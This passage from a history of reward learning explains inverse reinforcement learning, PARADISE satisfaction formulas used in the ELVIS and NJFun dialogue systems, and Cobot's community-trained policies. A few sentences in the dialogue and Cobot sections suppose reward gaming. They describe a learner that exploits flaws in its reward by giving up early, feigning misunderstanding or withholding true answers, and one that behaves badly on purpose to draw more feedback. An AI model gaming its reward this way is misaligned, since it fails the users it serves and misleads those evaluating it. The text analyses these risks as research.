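| Off the road on the right, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 |

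The last two drivers collided equally often, but the algorithm inferred very different reward weights for them. Collisions had a weight of 0.108 for the driver who returned to the road to hit cars. They had almost none for the driver who stayed in the middle lane, where the lane had a weight of 0.81. In this case the algorithm distinguished what the driver was trying to do from what happened incidentally. Abbeel and Ng pointed out that their theory guarantees only similar performance, not this distinction. There was also no true reward to measure the learner against, so the evidence is that the learned driving looked right and had similar averages. Because the researchers picked the policies themselves, the method also used some human evaluation, though it was supposed to need only demonstrations.

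### Demonstrators who make mistakes

Ng and Russell's condition assumes that every action the expert takes is optimal. If an expert in the two-state example goes to state 2 nine times and to state 1 once, both actions can be optimal only if the two rewards are equal, so a single mistake would cancel out the evidence from the other nine choices that state 2 has the higher reward.

Ramachandran and Amir replaced the strict condition with a probability. They assumed that the expert tends to choose better actions but sometimes chooses worse ones:

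P(a in state s) = e^(αQ(s, a)) / (sum of e^(αQ(s, b)) over all available actions b)

Under Luce's choice rule, the expert chooses each action with probability proportional to its strength, here e^(αQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Researchers often call a person who chooses this way noisily rational. The number α represents how reliable the expert is. At α = 0 every action is equally likely. When α is positive, mistakes that lose more value are less likely, and as α grows the expert almost always picks the best action.

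If the two states have rewards of 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, going to state 2 is worth 0.9 more than going to state 1. The expert chooses it 71% of the time if α is 1, and 98.9% of the time if α is 5. If both rewards are zero, the expert chooses each state half the time, whatever α is.

With α at 5, ten moves in a row to state 2 are about 900 times as probable under rewards of 0 and 1 as under rewards of zero. Rewards of zero satisfied the strict condition, but they explain these moves poorly because an expert with nothing to gain would have no reason to be so consistent. If one of the ten moves goes to state 1, the record is still about ten times as probable under rewards of 0 and 1 as under rewards of zero.

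Ramachandran and Amir used Bayes' theorem to combine these likelihoods with a prior, which gives each possible reward function a probability before the observer sees any behaviour. The result is a distribution over reward functions instead of one answer. The prior can express, for example, that most states have little or no reward. They proved that Ng and Russell's method finds the most probable reward function under one such prior, when the expert is perfect and the observer knows the whole policy. They also proved that a learner unsure of the reward does best by following the optimal policy for the average reward function in the distribution.

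Their experiments used no human demonstrators, only two kinds of imperfect simulated expert in randomly generated environments with 10 to 1,000 states. One expert had stopped learning slightly before reaching the best policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method recovered rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, and the policies it learned lost less reward. Neither expert made mistakes in exactly the way the formula assumes, so the results suggest that the method has some tolerance for a wrong model of human error.

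The method also requires a lot of computation, because the program needs the optimal policy for each of the many reward functions it considers. Ramachandran and Amir reduced this computation by changing the reward in small steps and adjusting the previous policy instead of computing a new one each time.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied a noisy choice rule to real drivers. They kept Abbeel and Ng's idea of matching the expert's average features but objected that many mixtures of policies can do this. If a driver spends half the time in each of two lanes, a learner could match the averages by driving some trips entirely in the left lane and the rest entirely in the right.

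Among all the probability distributions over routes that match the drivers' averages, Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the most entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability as evenly as those averages allow. For a road network, where a turn reliably leads to the intended street, this gives

P(route) = e^(reward of the route) / Z

where the reward is a weighted sum of the route's features and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and one additional unit of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely.

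To fit the weights, the program compares the drivers' average features with the averages the model predicts. If real trips include three left turns on average and the model predicts five, the program lowers the reward for left turns. It stops when the averages match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies here too. The likelihood has a single peak, as it does in the Bradley-Terry model.

Ramachandran and Amir's rule applies to each action separately, whereas this one applies to whole routes. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. A driver who follows the action-level rule takes the shared road half the time, so the two routes on it each have a 25% probability and the other has 50%. The route-level rule gives all three routes equal probability. Under the action-level rule, a route's probability depends on where the roads branch, so the best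 route may not be the most probable.

The data came from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS devices recorded more than 100,000 miles of driving over 12 weeks. The map had over 300,000 road segments. Twenty-two features described a route by its miles on each type of road and its number of each type of turn. Ziebart and colleagues discarded about 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, trained the models on a fifth of the rest, and tested them on the remaining 7,403. Each model predicted a trip's route from its start and destination.

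| Model | Average distance shared with the real route | Trips with at least 90% in common |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-level choice | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Action-level weights, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum-margin model is fitted by finding a reward that makes the observed routes clearly better than all others, and it works less well when drivers don't behave optimally. Both kinds of noisy model did better. The difference between them was small, though statistically significant, and Ziebart and colleagues' maximum-entropy model did only about six points better than assuming that taxis take the fastest route. Its advantage was clearer in the probabilities it assigned to real routes, which had an average log probability of −6.85, compared with −7.91 under the action-level model.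 If these are natural logarithms, a typical route was nearly three times as probable under the maximum-entropy model.

The fitted weights also showed what the drivers seemed to care about. Ziebart and colleagues converted them into seconds of driving. Each additional road segment, for instance, counted as an extra 1.4 seconds, which discouraged routes made up of many short streets. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) called a later version of this method the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning.

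### What demonstrations leave open

Noisy choice rules eliminate the all-zero reward but don't identify the true one. Adding the same amount to the reward of every state in the two-state example changes no choice, as with Bradley-Terry scores. The scale is also uncertain, because only the product of α and the rewards affects the probabilities. Rewards of 0 and 1 with α at 5 predict the same behaviour as rewards of 0 and 5 with α at 1, so the observer can't tell whether the expert chose more carefully or had more at stake.

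This hardly matters for a learner that faces the same task as the expert, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee holds without the right reward. It matters when circumstances change, and handling such changes was the main argument for inferring a reward. Suppose moving from state 1 to state 2 now carries a one-time penalty of 50. With a discount factor of 0.9, the future rewards from the move are worth 9 if the rewards are 0 and 1, and 900 if they are 0 and 100. Both sets of rewards explain the original behaviour, but the move is still worth making only under the second.

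An observer can narrow the possibilities by watching the expert in more than one environment. A single demonstration with the toll in place would rule out one of the two explanations. In 2017 Kareem Amin, Jiang and Singh studied a program that acts for a person in a series of tasks. Whenever it surprises the person by acting differently than they would have, they demonstrate what they wanted. The program tries to keep the number of surprises low. This makes better use of demonstrations, but it needs a person available to correct the program and situations varied enough to tell the possible explanations apart. For example, a two-minute demonstration on a simulated highway without pedestrians can't show how much a driver cares about them.

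The observer also has to assume how far ahead the expert plans. If the observer considers only the next few minutes, a driver who takes a slow road to avoid a traffic jam later seems to like slow roads. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu found in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the time horizon used in the calculation is critical to the accuracy of the estimated rewards.

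Systematic mistakes are a harder problem than random slips. The exponential rule assumes that people make an error less often the more reward it loses, and that their errors over many choices don't all lean in the same direction. Slotting was probably a mistake that backgammon experts shared, and a program inferring their goal from their games might conclude that they liked having an exposed checker in their home area. More games from the same experts would only strengthen that conclusion. The program could be given a better model of how people make mistakes, but that model would need information from another source, because behaviour alone doesn't show whether someone is pursuing an odd goal well or an ordinary goal badly.

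The GPS records in Ziebart and colleagues' taxi data contain only the drivers' choices. A driver and a passenger may want different routes, so the learned reward may not match the passenger's preferences.

Finally, some tasks are beyond any available demonstrator. The Gradient gives the example of making a simulated body run. A person can easily see whether it is running properly but could hardly specify how every joint should move. Inverse reinforcement learning can in principle produce a learner that outperforms its demonstrator, because a program may pursue the inferred goal with fewer mistakes, but it still needs someone who can make a reasonable attempt. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues gave this limitation as a reason for using comparisons. The exponential rule also works for comparisons. If only two behaviours are possible, Ziebart and colleagues' formula becomes the Bradley-Terry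 formula, with the total reward of each behaviour as its score.

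## User satisfaction as a reward in spoken dialogue systems, 1997-2002

In the late 1990s, researchers at AT&T Labs built systems that people could phone to hear their e-mail or find activities in New Jersey. Each time the caller spoke, the system had to choose what to say next, for example whether to confirm what the caller had said. Designers disagreed about such choices, so the researchers wanted the systems to learn them from experience. But a phone call doesn't end in a win or a loss, and plausible measures of its success can conflict.

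A 1995 comparison tested two train timetable systems, one of which asked callers to confirm the cities it had recognized before it went on. That system completed more requests than the other, but its calls were about twice as long. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) pointed out that the results didn't show whether the extra success was worth the extra time.

### From ratings to a formula

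PARADISE, short for "paradigm for dialogue system evaluation", uses callers' opinions to settle such trade-offs. Researchers give callers set tasks, such as finding an evening train from Turin to Milan, so that the right answer is known. After each call, the caller fills in a questionnaire, and the researchers combine the answers into one satisfaction rating. They also use logs and recordings to measure how well the task went and how much effort it took, for instance by counting utterances or repairs (utterances that correct a misunderstanding).

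The measure of success is

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

where P(A) is the share of details, such as cities and times, that came through correctly, and P(E) is the share expected by chance. A system that gets 79.5% right when chance would give 7.9% has a κ of 0.78. The correction for chance makes easy and hard tasks more comparable.

Because the measures come in different units, the researchers convert each into standard deviations above or below its average, written N(x). They then use linear regression, which finds the weights that predict the ratings with the smallest total squared error:

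Performance = α N(κ) − Σᵢ wᵢ N(cᵢ)

The cᵢ are the costs, and α and the wᵢ are the fitted weights. Measures that don't significantly improve the fit are dropped. Walker and colleagues noted that once the weights are known, the formula can predict ratings, so nobody needs to collect them any more.

The following example is invented. Four callers rate their calls on a scale from 8 to 40, and success is simply 1 or 0.

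| Call | Task completed | Repairs | Rating | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 2 | 36 | 37 |
| 2 | Yes | 6 | 26 | 25 |
| 3 | No | 2 | 28 | 27 |
| 4 | No | 6 | 14 | 15 |

Success averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so N(success) is 1 or −1. Repairs average 4 with a standard deviation of 2. The average rating is 26, and the best fit is

predicted rating = 26 + 5 N(success) − 6 N(repairs)

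A new call that succeeds after five repairs gets 26 + 5 − 3 = 28. A call that fails without any repairs gets 26 − 5 + 12 = 33. All four callers had calls with repairs, so the second prediction is a guess beyond the data. A learner rewarded by this formula might still find that giving up at the first misunderstanding earns a higher reward.

In 1997, Walker and colleagues used invented data for 16 callers to two timetable systems. Their formula penalized repairs with a weight of 0.78 and rewarded success with a weight of 0.40. The less successful system therefore scored higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. The formula left out the number of utterances because it was almost perfectly correlated with the number of repairs.

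### ELVIS learns to read e-mail

Walker (2000), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, used a PARADISE formula as a reward. The system, ELVIS, read people their e-mail over the phone. It could ask the caller one question at a time or let her make a full request at once. It also had three ways of summarising a folder and three ways of responding when several messages matched a request, such as reading the first one immediately or only listing them.

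For training, 73 people made three calls each, 219 in total, while ELVIS chose among these options at random. The regression on their ratings gave

Performance = 0.27 × completion + 0.54 × recognition − 0.09 × interruptions + 0.15 × rejections

with every measure in standard deviations. Completion was the caller's own report of having finished the task, and recognition was how well ELVIS understood her. Interruptions and rejections were the rates at which she talked over the system and at which it failed to understand her and said so. The formula explained 39% of the variation in ratings, and did about as well on calls left out of the fitting.

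The positive weight on rejections is odd, since callers presumably don't enjoy repeating themselves. Perhaps, at a given level of recognition, they preferred a system that said it had not understood to one that acted on a wrong guess. Used as a reward, however, the formula would give a system a higher score for claiming not to understand. ELVIS could do little to exploit this, because its designers had fixed how it handled rejections.

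Each training call received a single reward at the end. The program used the logs to estimate how often each choice led to each possible next state, then worked backwards from the ends of calls to find the value of every choice. Walker described the state with only four variables, which gave 18 states but still allowed more than a million policies.

ELVIS learned to ask one question at a time and to read the first matching message immediately. It also learned to begin with a detailed summary and use shorter ones later. But Walker used the short summary throughout the test, because choosing between the two required knowing how far the caller had got through the experimental tasks.

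Six new people then made 18 calls. Their average rating was 31.7, compared with 27.5 in training, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Part of the gain may have come from asking one question at a time, since training calls that did this had averaged 28.9.

The formula explains little of the improvement. Reported completion rose from 85% to 94%, but recognition and rejections hardly changed, and callers interrupted about twice as often per call, which counts against the system. The ratings may have risen because of factors the formula omits, or the six test callers may have been easier to please.

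### NJFun and a reward from the logs

Singh, Litman and colleagues (2002), in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, chose a different reward for NJFun, a guide to activities in New Jersey. NJFun needed an activity, a place and a time of day from each caller. It learned when to ask open or narrow questions and when to confirm what it had heard. Walker was one of the researchers, and some of the others also worked on Cobot, a program that took rewards directly from its users.

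Seven features made up the state:

- whether NJFun had greeted the caller
- which detail it was working on
- how confident the speech recogniser was, or whether the caller had confirmed or denied the value
- whether it had obtained a value
- how often it had asked
- whether the recogniser had been listening for a narrow or wide range of answers
- whether there had been trouble earlier in the call

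Only 62 states could occur. NJFun had two options in 42 of them, which made 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, possible policies. The researchers left out other information that might have helped, because a larger state space would have required more calls.

In training, 54 AT&T employees completed 311 calls with set tasks, such as finding a morning wine tasting near Lambertville. NJFun chose between its two options at random, so the researchers had to write prompts that made sense in any combination. It began 155 calls with a narrow question and 156 with an open one. Eight states near the end of calls came up fewer than ten times each, so the estimates for them were less reliable.

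The reward was +1 if NJFun searched its database for exactly the activity, place and time in the assigned task, and −1 otherwise. A program could calculate this from the logs. Callers also rated every call, but NJFun did not learn from the ratings.

Under the learned policy, the system opened with "How may I help you?", asked narrower questions if it had to ask again, and mostly confirmed details when the speech recogniser's confidence score was low. Another 21 employees tested the policy in 124 calls.

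| Measure and range | Training | Test | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact completion, the reward (−1 to 1) | 0.048 | 0.274 | 0.059 |
| Completion with partial credit (−1 to 3) | 1.72 | 2.18 | 0.029 |
| Accuracy of the details (0 to 3) | 2.48 | 2.67 | 0.038 |
| Caller's verdict: bad, so-so or good (−1 to 1) | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Easy to find a place (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.39 | 0.98 |
| Knew what to say (1 to 5) | 3.71 | 3.64 | 0.71 |
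| NJFun understood me (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.52 | 0.58 |
| Would use it regularly (1 to 5) | 2.87 | 2.72 | 0.55 |

Exact completion rose from 52% to 64% of calls, slightly short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The two related measures improved significantly, but none of the callers' ratings did. Fewer callers gave very high or very low ratings, and Singh and colleagues could not firmly explain why. Random choices may have made some training calls unusually smooth and others unusually awkward.

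The improvement was also uneven. Completion rose from 46% to 69% on the last four tasks but fell, not significantly, from 66% to 55% on the first two. Singh and colleagues suggested that the policy suited experienced callers. But everyone was told to do the tasks in the same order, so the tasks themselves could also explain the difference.

It is less clear that learning beat a good designer. Singh and colleagues compared policies using the training calls in which NJFun's random choices happened to match each one. The 12 calls that matched the learned policy had an average reward of 0.67, while the 11 that matched a simple policy of always asking open questions and always confirming averaged 0.27. But the 12 calls had also helped to select the learned policy, which biases their average upward. In the actual test, the learned policy averaged 0.27, the same as the simple policy had in the training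 calls.

### Completing the task and pleasing the caller

NJFun's task completion rate rose from 52% to 64%, but its ratings did not noticeably improve. Callers may still have cared about completion. The rise was about a quarter of a standard deviation, and if NJFun's callers had given completion the same weight as ELVIS's callers did (0.27), it would have raised their satisfaction by only about 0.06 standard deviations, which is far too little to detect in 124 calls.

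The two rewards can also disagree about a single call. A caller who writes down the wrong meeting time without noticing may report that she completed the task, and the system would get credit under ELVIS's formula. Under NJFun's reward, a search for the wrong time would count as a failure however pleased the caller was. Walker used callers' reports because earlier results suggested that these reports predicted satisfaction better than an objective check did.

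Callers could complete their tasks with any of ELVIS's strategies, so Walker expected that a reward for completion alone would have found no difference between the strategies. Completion is also hard to check outside an experiment, because often only the user knows what the goal was (Su, Gašić and Young, *Reward estimation for dialogue policy optimisation*, 2018).

Neither experiment compared the two kinds of reward in the same system, and Singh and colleagues left a learned reward for NJFun to future work. Designers generally continued to write rewards by hand. Paek (2006) wrote in *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems* that they typically set a small penalty for every turn and a large reward or penalty at the end of the dialogue, almost always by intuition. He questioned how well such simple rewards reflected real users' reactions.

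### Trouble with the questionnaires

A reward fitted to satisfaction ratings can only be as good as the ratings. Hone and Graham (2000), in *Towards a tool for the Subjective Assessment of Speech System Interfaces (SASSI)*, argued that the PARADISE questions were based on neither theory nor well-conducted research. They also objected to adding up the answers, which makes sense only if all the questions measure the same thing. ELVIS's questionnaire asked, among other things, whether the system was easy to understand, whether it was slow to reply, and whether the caller would use it regularly. In the total score, a clearer voice could therefore make up for worse choices about what to say. Larsen (2003), in *Assessment of spoken dialogue system usability*, similarly found that most subjective measures were ad hoc and rarely validated.

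Hone and Graham proposed a questionnaire that was meant to be better, but in 2014 Hone was still calling for researchers to collect enough data to validate it, in *Usability measurement for speech systems*.

Hajdinjak and Mihelič (2006), in *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework*, found a problem that matters more for reinforcement learning. They tested a weather information service in two experiments, with 76 and then 68 users. In both, a person secretly did the speech understanding so that recognition errors wouldn't dominate the results. This person also chose the replies in the first experiment, but a program chose them in the second. For each experiment, they fitted a formula to users' answers to the four questions they thought best reflected the quality of those choices. The two formulas had no measure in common.

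In the first experiment, the strongest predictor of low ratings was the number of times the service replied that it did not have the requested information. A learner trained to maximize the predicted rating could raise its score by avoiding such replies, even when they were true. In the second experiment, this number no longer predicted ratings. Changing how the service chose its replies had changed what predicted satisfaction, and a reinforcement learner changes how it chooses replies throughout training.

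### How close it came to a reward model

ELVIS's training followed the same three steps as RLHF does today. The PARADISE formula was, in a broad sense, a reward model, though it was fitted to ratings instead of comparisons.

ELVIS's formula was a very limited reward model. It took only four numbers per call, whereas a chatbot's reward model takes the whole answer as input. Two calls with the same four numbers got the same reward, even if one had been far more confusing. People also had to score speech recognition by hand from the recordings, so ELVIS could not calculate its reward during a call.

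Walker fitted the formula to calls with random choices and did not refit it as the policy changed. She recognised that callers' preferences might shift as they gained experience. The *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes tests in which researchers fitted a formula to one system and applied it to another. The predictions were much better for TOOT, a train timetable system, than for ANNIE, a voice dialling system. The survey adds that PARADISE could not distinguish between groups of users.

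Rating whole calls also left the credit assignment problem unsolved, since the average training call had 20 caller turns but produced only one reward. Walker and colleagues had proposed applying the formula to parts of a call, but this assumes that the same factors matter in a part as in the whole call, and they wanted researchers to test that assumption. In 2008, TAMER instead fitted its model to a trainer's responses during the task.

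ELVIS could work with such a crude reward partly because its designers had written every option in advance and callers could complete their tasks with any combination of them. A chatbot, by contrast, can produce almost any text, including text that a reward model scores far too highly.

Satisfaction-based rewards did not become standard in dialogue research. Ultes, Miehle and Minker (2017), in *On the Applicability of a User Satisfaction-based Reward for Dialogue Policy Learning*, wrote that researchers still usually relied on objective criteria such as task success. The three instead used a running estimate of user satisfaction as the reward, and with simulated users it did at least as well as task success.

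## Cobot: reward and punishment from an online community, 2000-2001

ELVIS and NJFun dealt with one caller at a time and got that caller's opinion after the call. Cobot received rewards and punishments from a community of people while it was talking to them. These people wanted different things from it, and most of the time they gave it no feedback.

Cobot operated in LambdaMOO, a text-only online world that Pavel Curtis founded at the Xerox PARC research laboratory in 1990. Users move between the rooms of a mansion and read a running account of what everyone in the same room says and does. Besides talking, they can perform actions with commands called verbs. When a user named HFh types "comfort buster", the others in the room read that HFh comforts Buster. LambdaMOO had about 5,000 active accounts in 2000, and many of its users had known each other for years.

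*Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2000) described a first version of Cobot that mostly responded to people. It connected like any other user and spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public room that usually held five to twenty people. It counted who did what to whom, so it could tell users who interacted with them most or who behaved most like them. About 3 of every 1,000 events in the room were directed at Cobot before it offered these statistics, and over 50 were afterwards, more than double the figure for the next most popular character. Interest jumped again when the researchers improved its conversation, which suggests that users valued novelty.

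### Nine actions and two kinds of feedback

The researchers then wanted Cobot to do things unprompted. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, in *Cobot*, argued that hand-written rules for when to do what would be inaccurate and soon out of date, so they had the program learn from its users instead. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions:

- stay silent
- announce that it wanted to discuss sports
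- announce that it wanted to discuss politics
- quote a sentence from the sports section of the *Boston Globe*
- quote a sentence from the paper's political section
- start a roll call with a noun from the recent conversation
- start a roll call with a verb phrase from the recent conversation
- comment on the mood of the room, for example "It sure is quiet"
- introduce two users whom it had not yet seen interact

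Roll calls were a popular word game in LambdaMOO. Someone would announce, for example, "TIRED OF LEWINSKY ROLL CALL", and everyone who was tired of hearing about Monica Lewinsky would join in.

Any user could type "reward" or "punish" at any time. Cobot also counted some ordinary verbs, such as "hug" and "spank", as weaker rewards and punishments. It credited any feedback to the latest of its nine actions and, to some extent, to earlier ones. This could credit the wrong action, because Cobot still answered questions and returned hugs as before. If a user hugged it for a good answer two minutes after a roll call, Cobot credited the hug to the roll call. Users had been hugging and spanking Cobot long before it could learn from this, so such mistakes were probably common.

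The policy was linear, with one weight per action for each feature of the situation. A positive weight made that action more likely when the feature was present. The features included how active the user was, how many of their usual companions were there, which kinds of verb people had recently used, and whether anyone had just started a roll call. One feature, the bias, was always 1, so its weights reflected which actions the user liked in general.

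To adjust the weights, Isbell and colleagues used a policy-gradient method, which changes a policy directly so that rewarded actions become more likely. They did not spell out their variant, but a standard version adds up the weights for each action, multiplied by the values of their features, and converts the totals into probabilities with Luce's rule, using e^total as the strength. After Cobot acts and receives a reward r, the weights for a feature with value x change as follows:

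action taken: α × r × x × (1 − P)

every other action: −α × r × x × P

Here P is the action's current probability and α is the learning rate. All weights start at zero, so each of the nine actions starts with a probability of 1/9, or 11%. Suppose α is 0.5, the bias is the only feature, and a user rewards a roll call with r = 1. The weight for that kind of roll call rises by 0.44 and the other eight fall by 0.06, which raises the roll call's probability to 17%. A punishment of the same size would have lowered it from 11% to 7%.

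### A separate policy for each user

Cobot learned a separate policy for every user who trained it, and chose its actions from a mixture of the policies of those present. Isbell and colleagues gave three reasons for this design. People differ so much that the program had to consider who was in the room. Learning also had to be fast, because users who saw no effect would stop training it, and a single policy would have needed extra features to record which of some 250 people were present. They also expected a few users to give far more feedback than the rest and didn't want those users to control Cobot's behavior.

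Suppose one user has trained Cobot to start roll calls 99% of the time, and nine others have taught it nothing, so their policies give the two kinds of roll call a combined probability of 22%. If all ten users count equally, Cobot starts a roll call 30% of the time. When the first user leaves, the probability returns to 22%. If all the feedback had gone into one policy, the first user's preferences would have affected everyone, including people who were never in the room with that user.

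The researchers cited Shelton's *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning* (2000) for the details of the mixture. The paper considers a television that picks programmes for whoever is in the room, with a dial that each resident can use to reward it. If one person habitually turns the dial twice as far as another, adding up the rewards would give them twice the influence, which they shouldn't have.

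Shelton therefore gave each person a fixed amount of voting power, which they could concentrate on the situations they cared about most:

P(action a in situation x) = Σₛ αₛ(x) vₛ(x, a) / Σₛ αₛ(x)

The sums run over the people present. Here vₛ(x, a) is the share of person s's vote that goes to action a, and αₛ(x) is the part of their voting power that they use on situation x.

A program that learns people's votes directly can choose badly when someone leaves. Suppose Ann wants only action 1, while Ben wants an even mix of actions 1 and 2. With both in the room, Ben gets his mix if all his votes go to action 2, so the program learns to give him those votes. When Ann leaves, the program always takes action 2, even though Ben still wants the mix. Shelton's solution was to learn what each person likes and recalculate the votes for whoever is present. The program looks for a Nash equilibrium, a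 set of votes in which nobody could do better by changing only their own.

In one of Shelton's simulations, a program could travel around either of two loops, and two simulated people each rewarded it for a different one. A learner that maximised the sum of their rewards gained nothing by leaving the loop it had settled on, so it satisfied only one of them. Shelton's program chose a loop at random each time it came to the junction. He tested the method only in simulation, and it is not clear that Cobot used the same algorithm. Isbell and colleagues described Cobot's as a policy-gradient method.

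### Five months in the Living Room

Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000), in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, first tried the software on a separate program in a private room, where a few friendly users helped them decide how often it should speak. The public experiment ran from 10 May to 10 October 2000. Cobot took 63,123 actions, about one every three and a half minutes, and people responded to 3,171 of them, about one in twenty.

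Those responses came from 254 users, an average of 12 or 13 each. With nine actions to judge, that is fewer than two responses per action, before allowing for any effect of the situation. Most users gave less than the average suggests:

| Responses given | Users |
|---|---|
| 20 or fewer | 218 |
| 21 to 49 | 21 |
| 50 or more | 15 |

The researchers called the most dedicated trainers Cobot's "parents". One of them, User M, responded to 594 actions, nearly a fifth of the actions that got any response. User S, another of the most active, responded to 69. The strength of their feedback also differed, because users could reward the same action repeatedly and hugs counted for less. It averaged 1.0 per action for M and 1.5 for S, so adding up rewards would have given S's opinion of an action more weight than M's.

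For most users, Cobot's learned policy stayed close to random, perhaps because they had no strong preferences or gave too little feedback for Cobot to detect any.

User M's policy started a roll call 99% of the time. Isbell and colleagues measured how concentrated a policy was by its entropy, which is 2.2 when all nine actions are equally likely and 0 when only one ever occurs. M's policy had an entropy of 0.03. An even split between the two kinds of roll call would have given about 0.7, so the policy must have chosen the same kind almost every time.

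User S's policy favored a single action much less strongly. Under it, Cobot commented on the mood of the room 38% of the time. The policy's entropy was 1.93, about as high as it can be with that 38% fixed, so the other eight actions must have been almost equally likely.

The researchers also compared three rankings of the nine actions for each of these users: by the average reward the user gave, by probability in the learned policy, and by how much more often Cobot took the action when the user was present. The rankings agreed almost perfectly for M and very closely for S. Cobot's behaviour shifted towards their preferences when either of them came into the room and became more even again when they left.

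### Preferences that depended on the situation

To find out whether any policies depended on the situation, Isbell and colleagues treated each feature's nine weights as a vector and measured its angle to the vector of the bias's nine weights. If a user's preferences are the same in all situations, each piece of feedback changes both sets of weights in the same proportions, and the vectors point the same way. A wide angle means that the user rewarded different actions when the feature was strong. For most users, including M, the angles were small. The table shows the exceptions above 10 degrees, with the researchers' interpretations.

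| User | Feature | Angle | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | Recent or repeated roll calls | 40° | Disliked roll calls more when they were repetitive |
| O | Amount of activity | 27–33° | Similar effect |
| B | Presence of people who often addressed B | 10° | Perhaps ignored Cobot when among friends |
| C | Recent roll calls by others | 34° | Had strong preferences while others were playing |
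| P | Which room Cobot was in | 22° | Wanted different behaviour in private |

User P had followed Cobot to its own room, where it was usually alone and acted more often, and trained it there.

The researchers said the results matched their own observations of these users, but acknowledged that this evidence was anecdotal. They checked many features for each user and did not report how often angles of this size would arise by chance. The results for O and C are plausible, since people could well tire of a repetitive game, but B's angle is too small to mean much.

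### Did falling reward mean failure?

The average reward per action fell over the five months, which in most reinforcement learning experiments would mean the program was getting worse. Isbell and colleagues argued that average reward was the wrong measure here, for two reasons. Users' tastes drifted, so a joke that was fun in May could be irritating by August. And users whose preferences stayed the same gave less feedback once Cobot behaved as they wished, because they saw no need to keep rewarding it or to punish an occasional mistake.

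The graph of rewards partly supports them. They also plotted total feedback, counting punishments as positive, and this fell too. If users had simply grown angrier and punished Cobot more, the total would have risen. So people were responding less overall, but the graph doesn't show why.

Isbell and colleagues offered Users M and S as strong evidence that satisfied users give less feedback. Both had clear preferences, Cobot learned them, and both gave less feedback over time. But they might have become bored or tired of typing "reward". Visiting less often could also explain the decline, since the graph seems to count all of Cobot's actions, including those taken while they were away. Two users are also very few to generalise from.

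A lack of feedback could even mean strong disapproval. In *Cobot in LambdaMOO*, Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006) wrote that users could gag any object to hide what it said, and could use another command to stop Cobot speaking aloud for a while. Some users complained that Cobot had made the Living Room noisier. Someone who had gagged Cobot was unlikely to punish it, and the researchers did not report how many people gagged it during the experiment.

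The graph also makes it hard to tell when interest fell, because each point shows the average since the start. Suppose, for illustration, that users gave 0.15 units of feedback per action for the first 10,000 actions and a steady 0.03 after that. The plotted average would be 0.09 after 20,000 actions, 0.07 after 30,000 and 0.05 after 60,000. It would keep falling for months after users' behaviour had stopped changing. An early burst of curiosity could therefore produce much the same curve as a gradual rise in satisfaction.

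The matching policies are better evidence, but for a narrower claim. The algorithm derived M's policy from M's rewards, so their close match mainly shows that the algorithm worked. The change in Cobot's behaviour when M arrived shows that the mixture worked as well. Neither shows that M or the other people there enjoyed the Living Room more with constant roll calls.

A control group could have helped. For example, Cobot might have used its learned policies on randomly chosen days and picked actions at random on the others. The same users would then have seen both versions, and changes in their tastes would have affected both about equally. The researchers would still have needed a measure other than reward, such as asking people which days they preferred, because satisfied users might have given the least feedback on the best days. Isbell and colleagues thought it virtually impossible to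 replicate an experiment in a community like LambdaMOO, so a comparison within the original five months was probably the only chance.

Later work makes Isbell and colleagues' explanation for the falling reward more plausible. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), trainers almost stopped giving feedback once a program behaved correctly. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that fatigue could also explain such declines. However, its controlled experiment showed that people judge the same action differently depending on how the learner behaved before. Isbell and colleagues were therefore right that falling reward did not prove failure. Their data show that Cobot learned what a few persistent users had rewarded, but not that it pleased the community.

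If satisfied people do stop giving rewards, their silence can easily mislead a learner. With the simple update above, a reward of zero changes nothing, so a policy that users like stays as it is. But many versions subtract the reward the learner expected, so when a user who used to give rewards often stops, the result is negative and the action becomes less likely. A learner that plans ahead might even collect more reward by behaving badly now and then, so that people start rewarding it again when it improves. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately made a program behave worse whenever its trainer's feedback slowed down. The program got more feedback, but it performed worse.

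## Sophie's Kitchen: how people actually give rewards, 2002-2008

Cobot's users rewarded it whenever they liked, and its designers could only guess afterwards what the users had meant. Two projects from 2002 instead borrowed clicker training from animal trainers. In clicker training, a dog first learns that the click of a small device means food is coming. The trainer then clicks at the moment the dog does what she wants. Bruce Blumberg and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab built an animated dog that people could clicker-train to act on spoken cues. Frédéric Kaplan and colleagues used the technique to teach sequences of actions to AIBO, Sony's robot dog.

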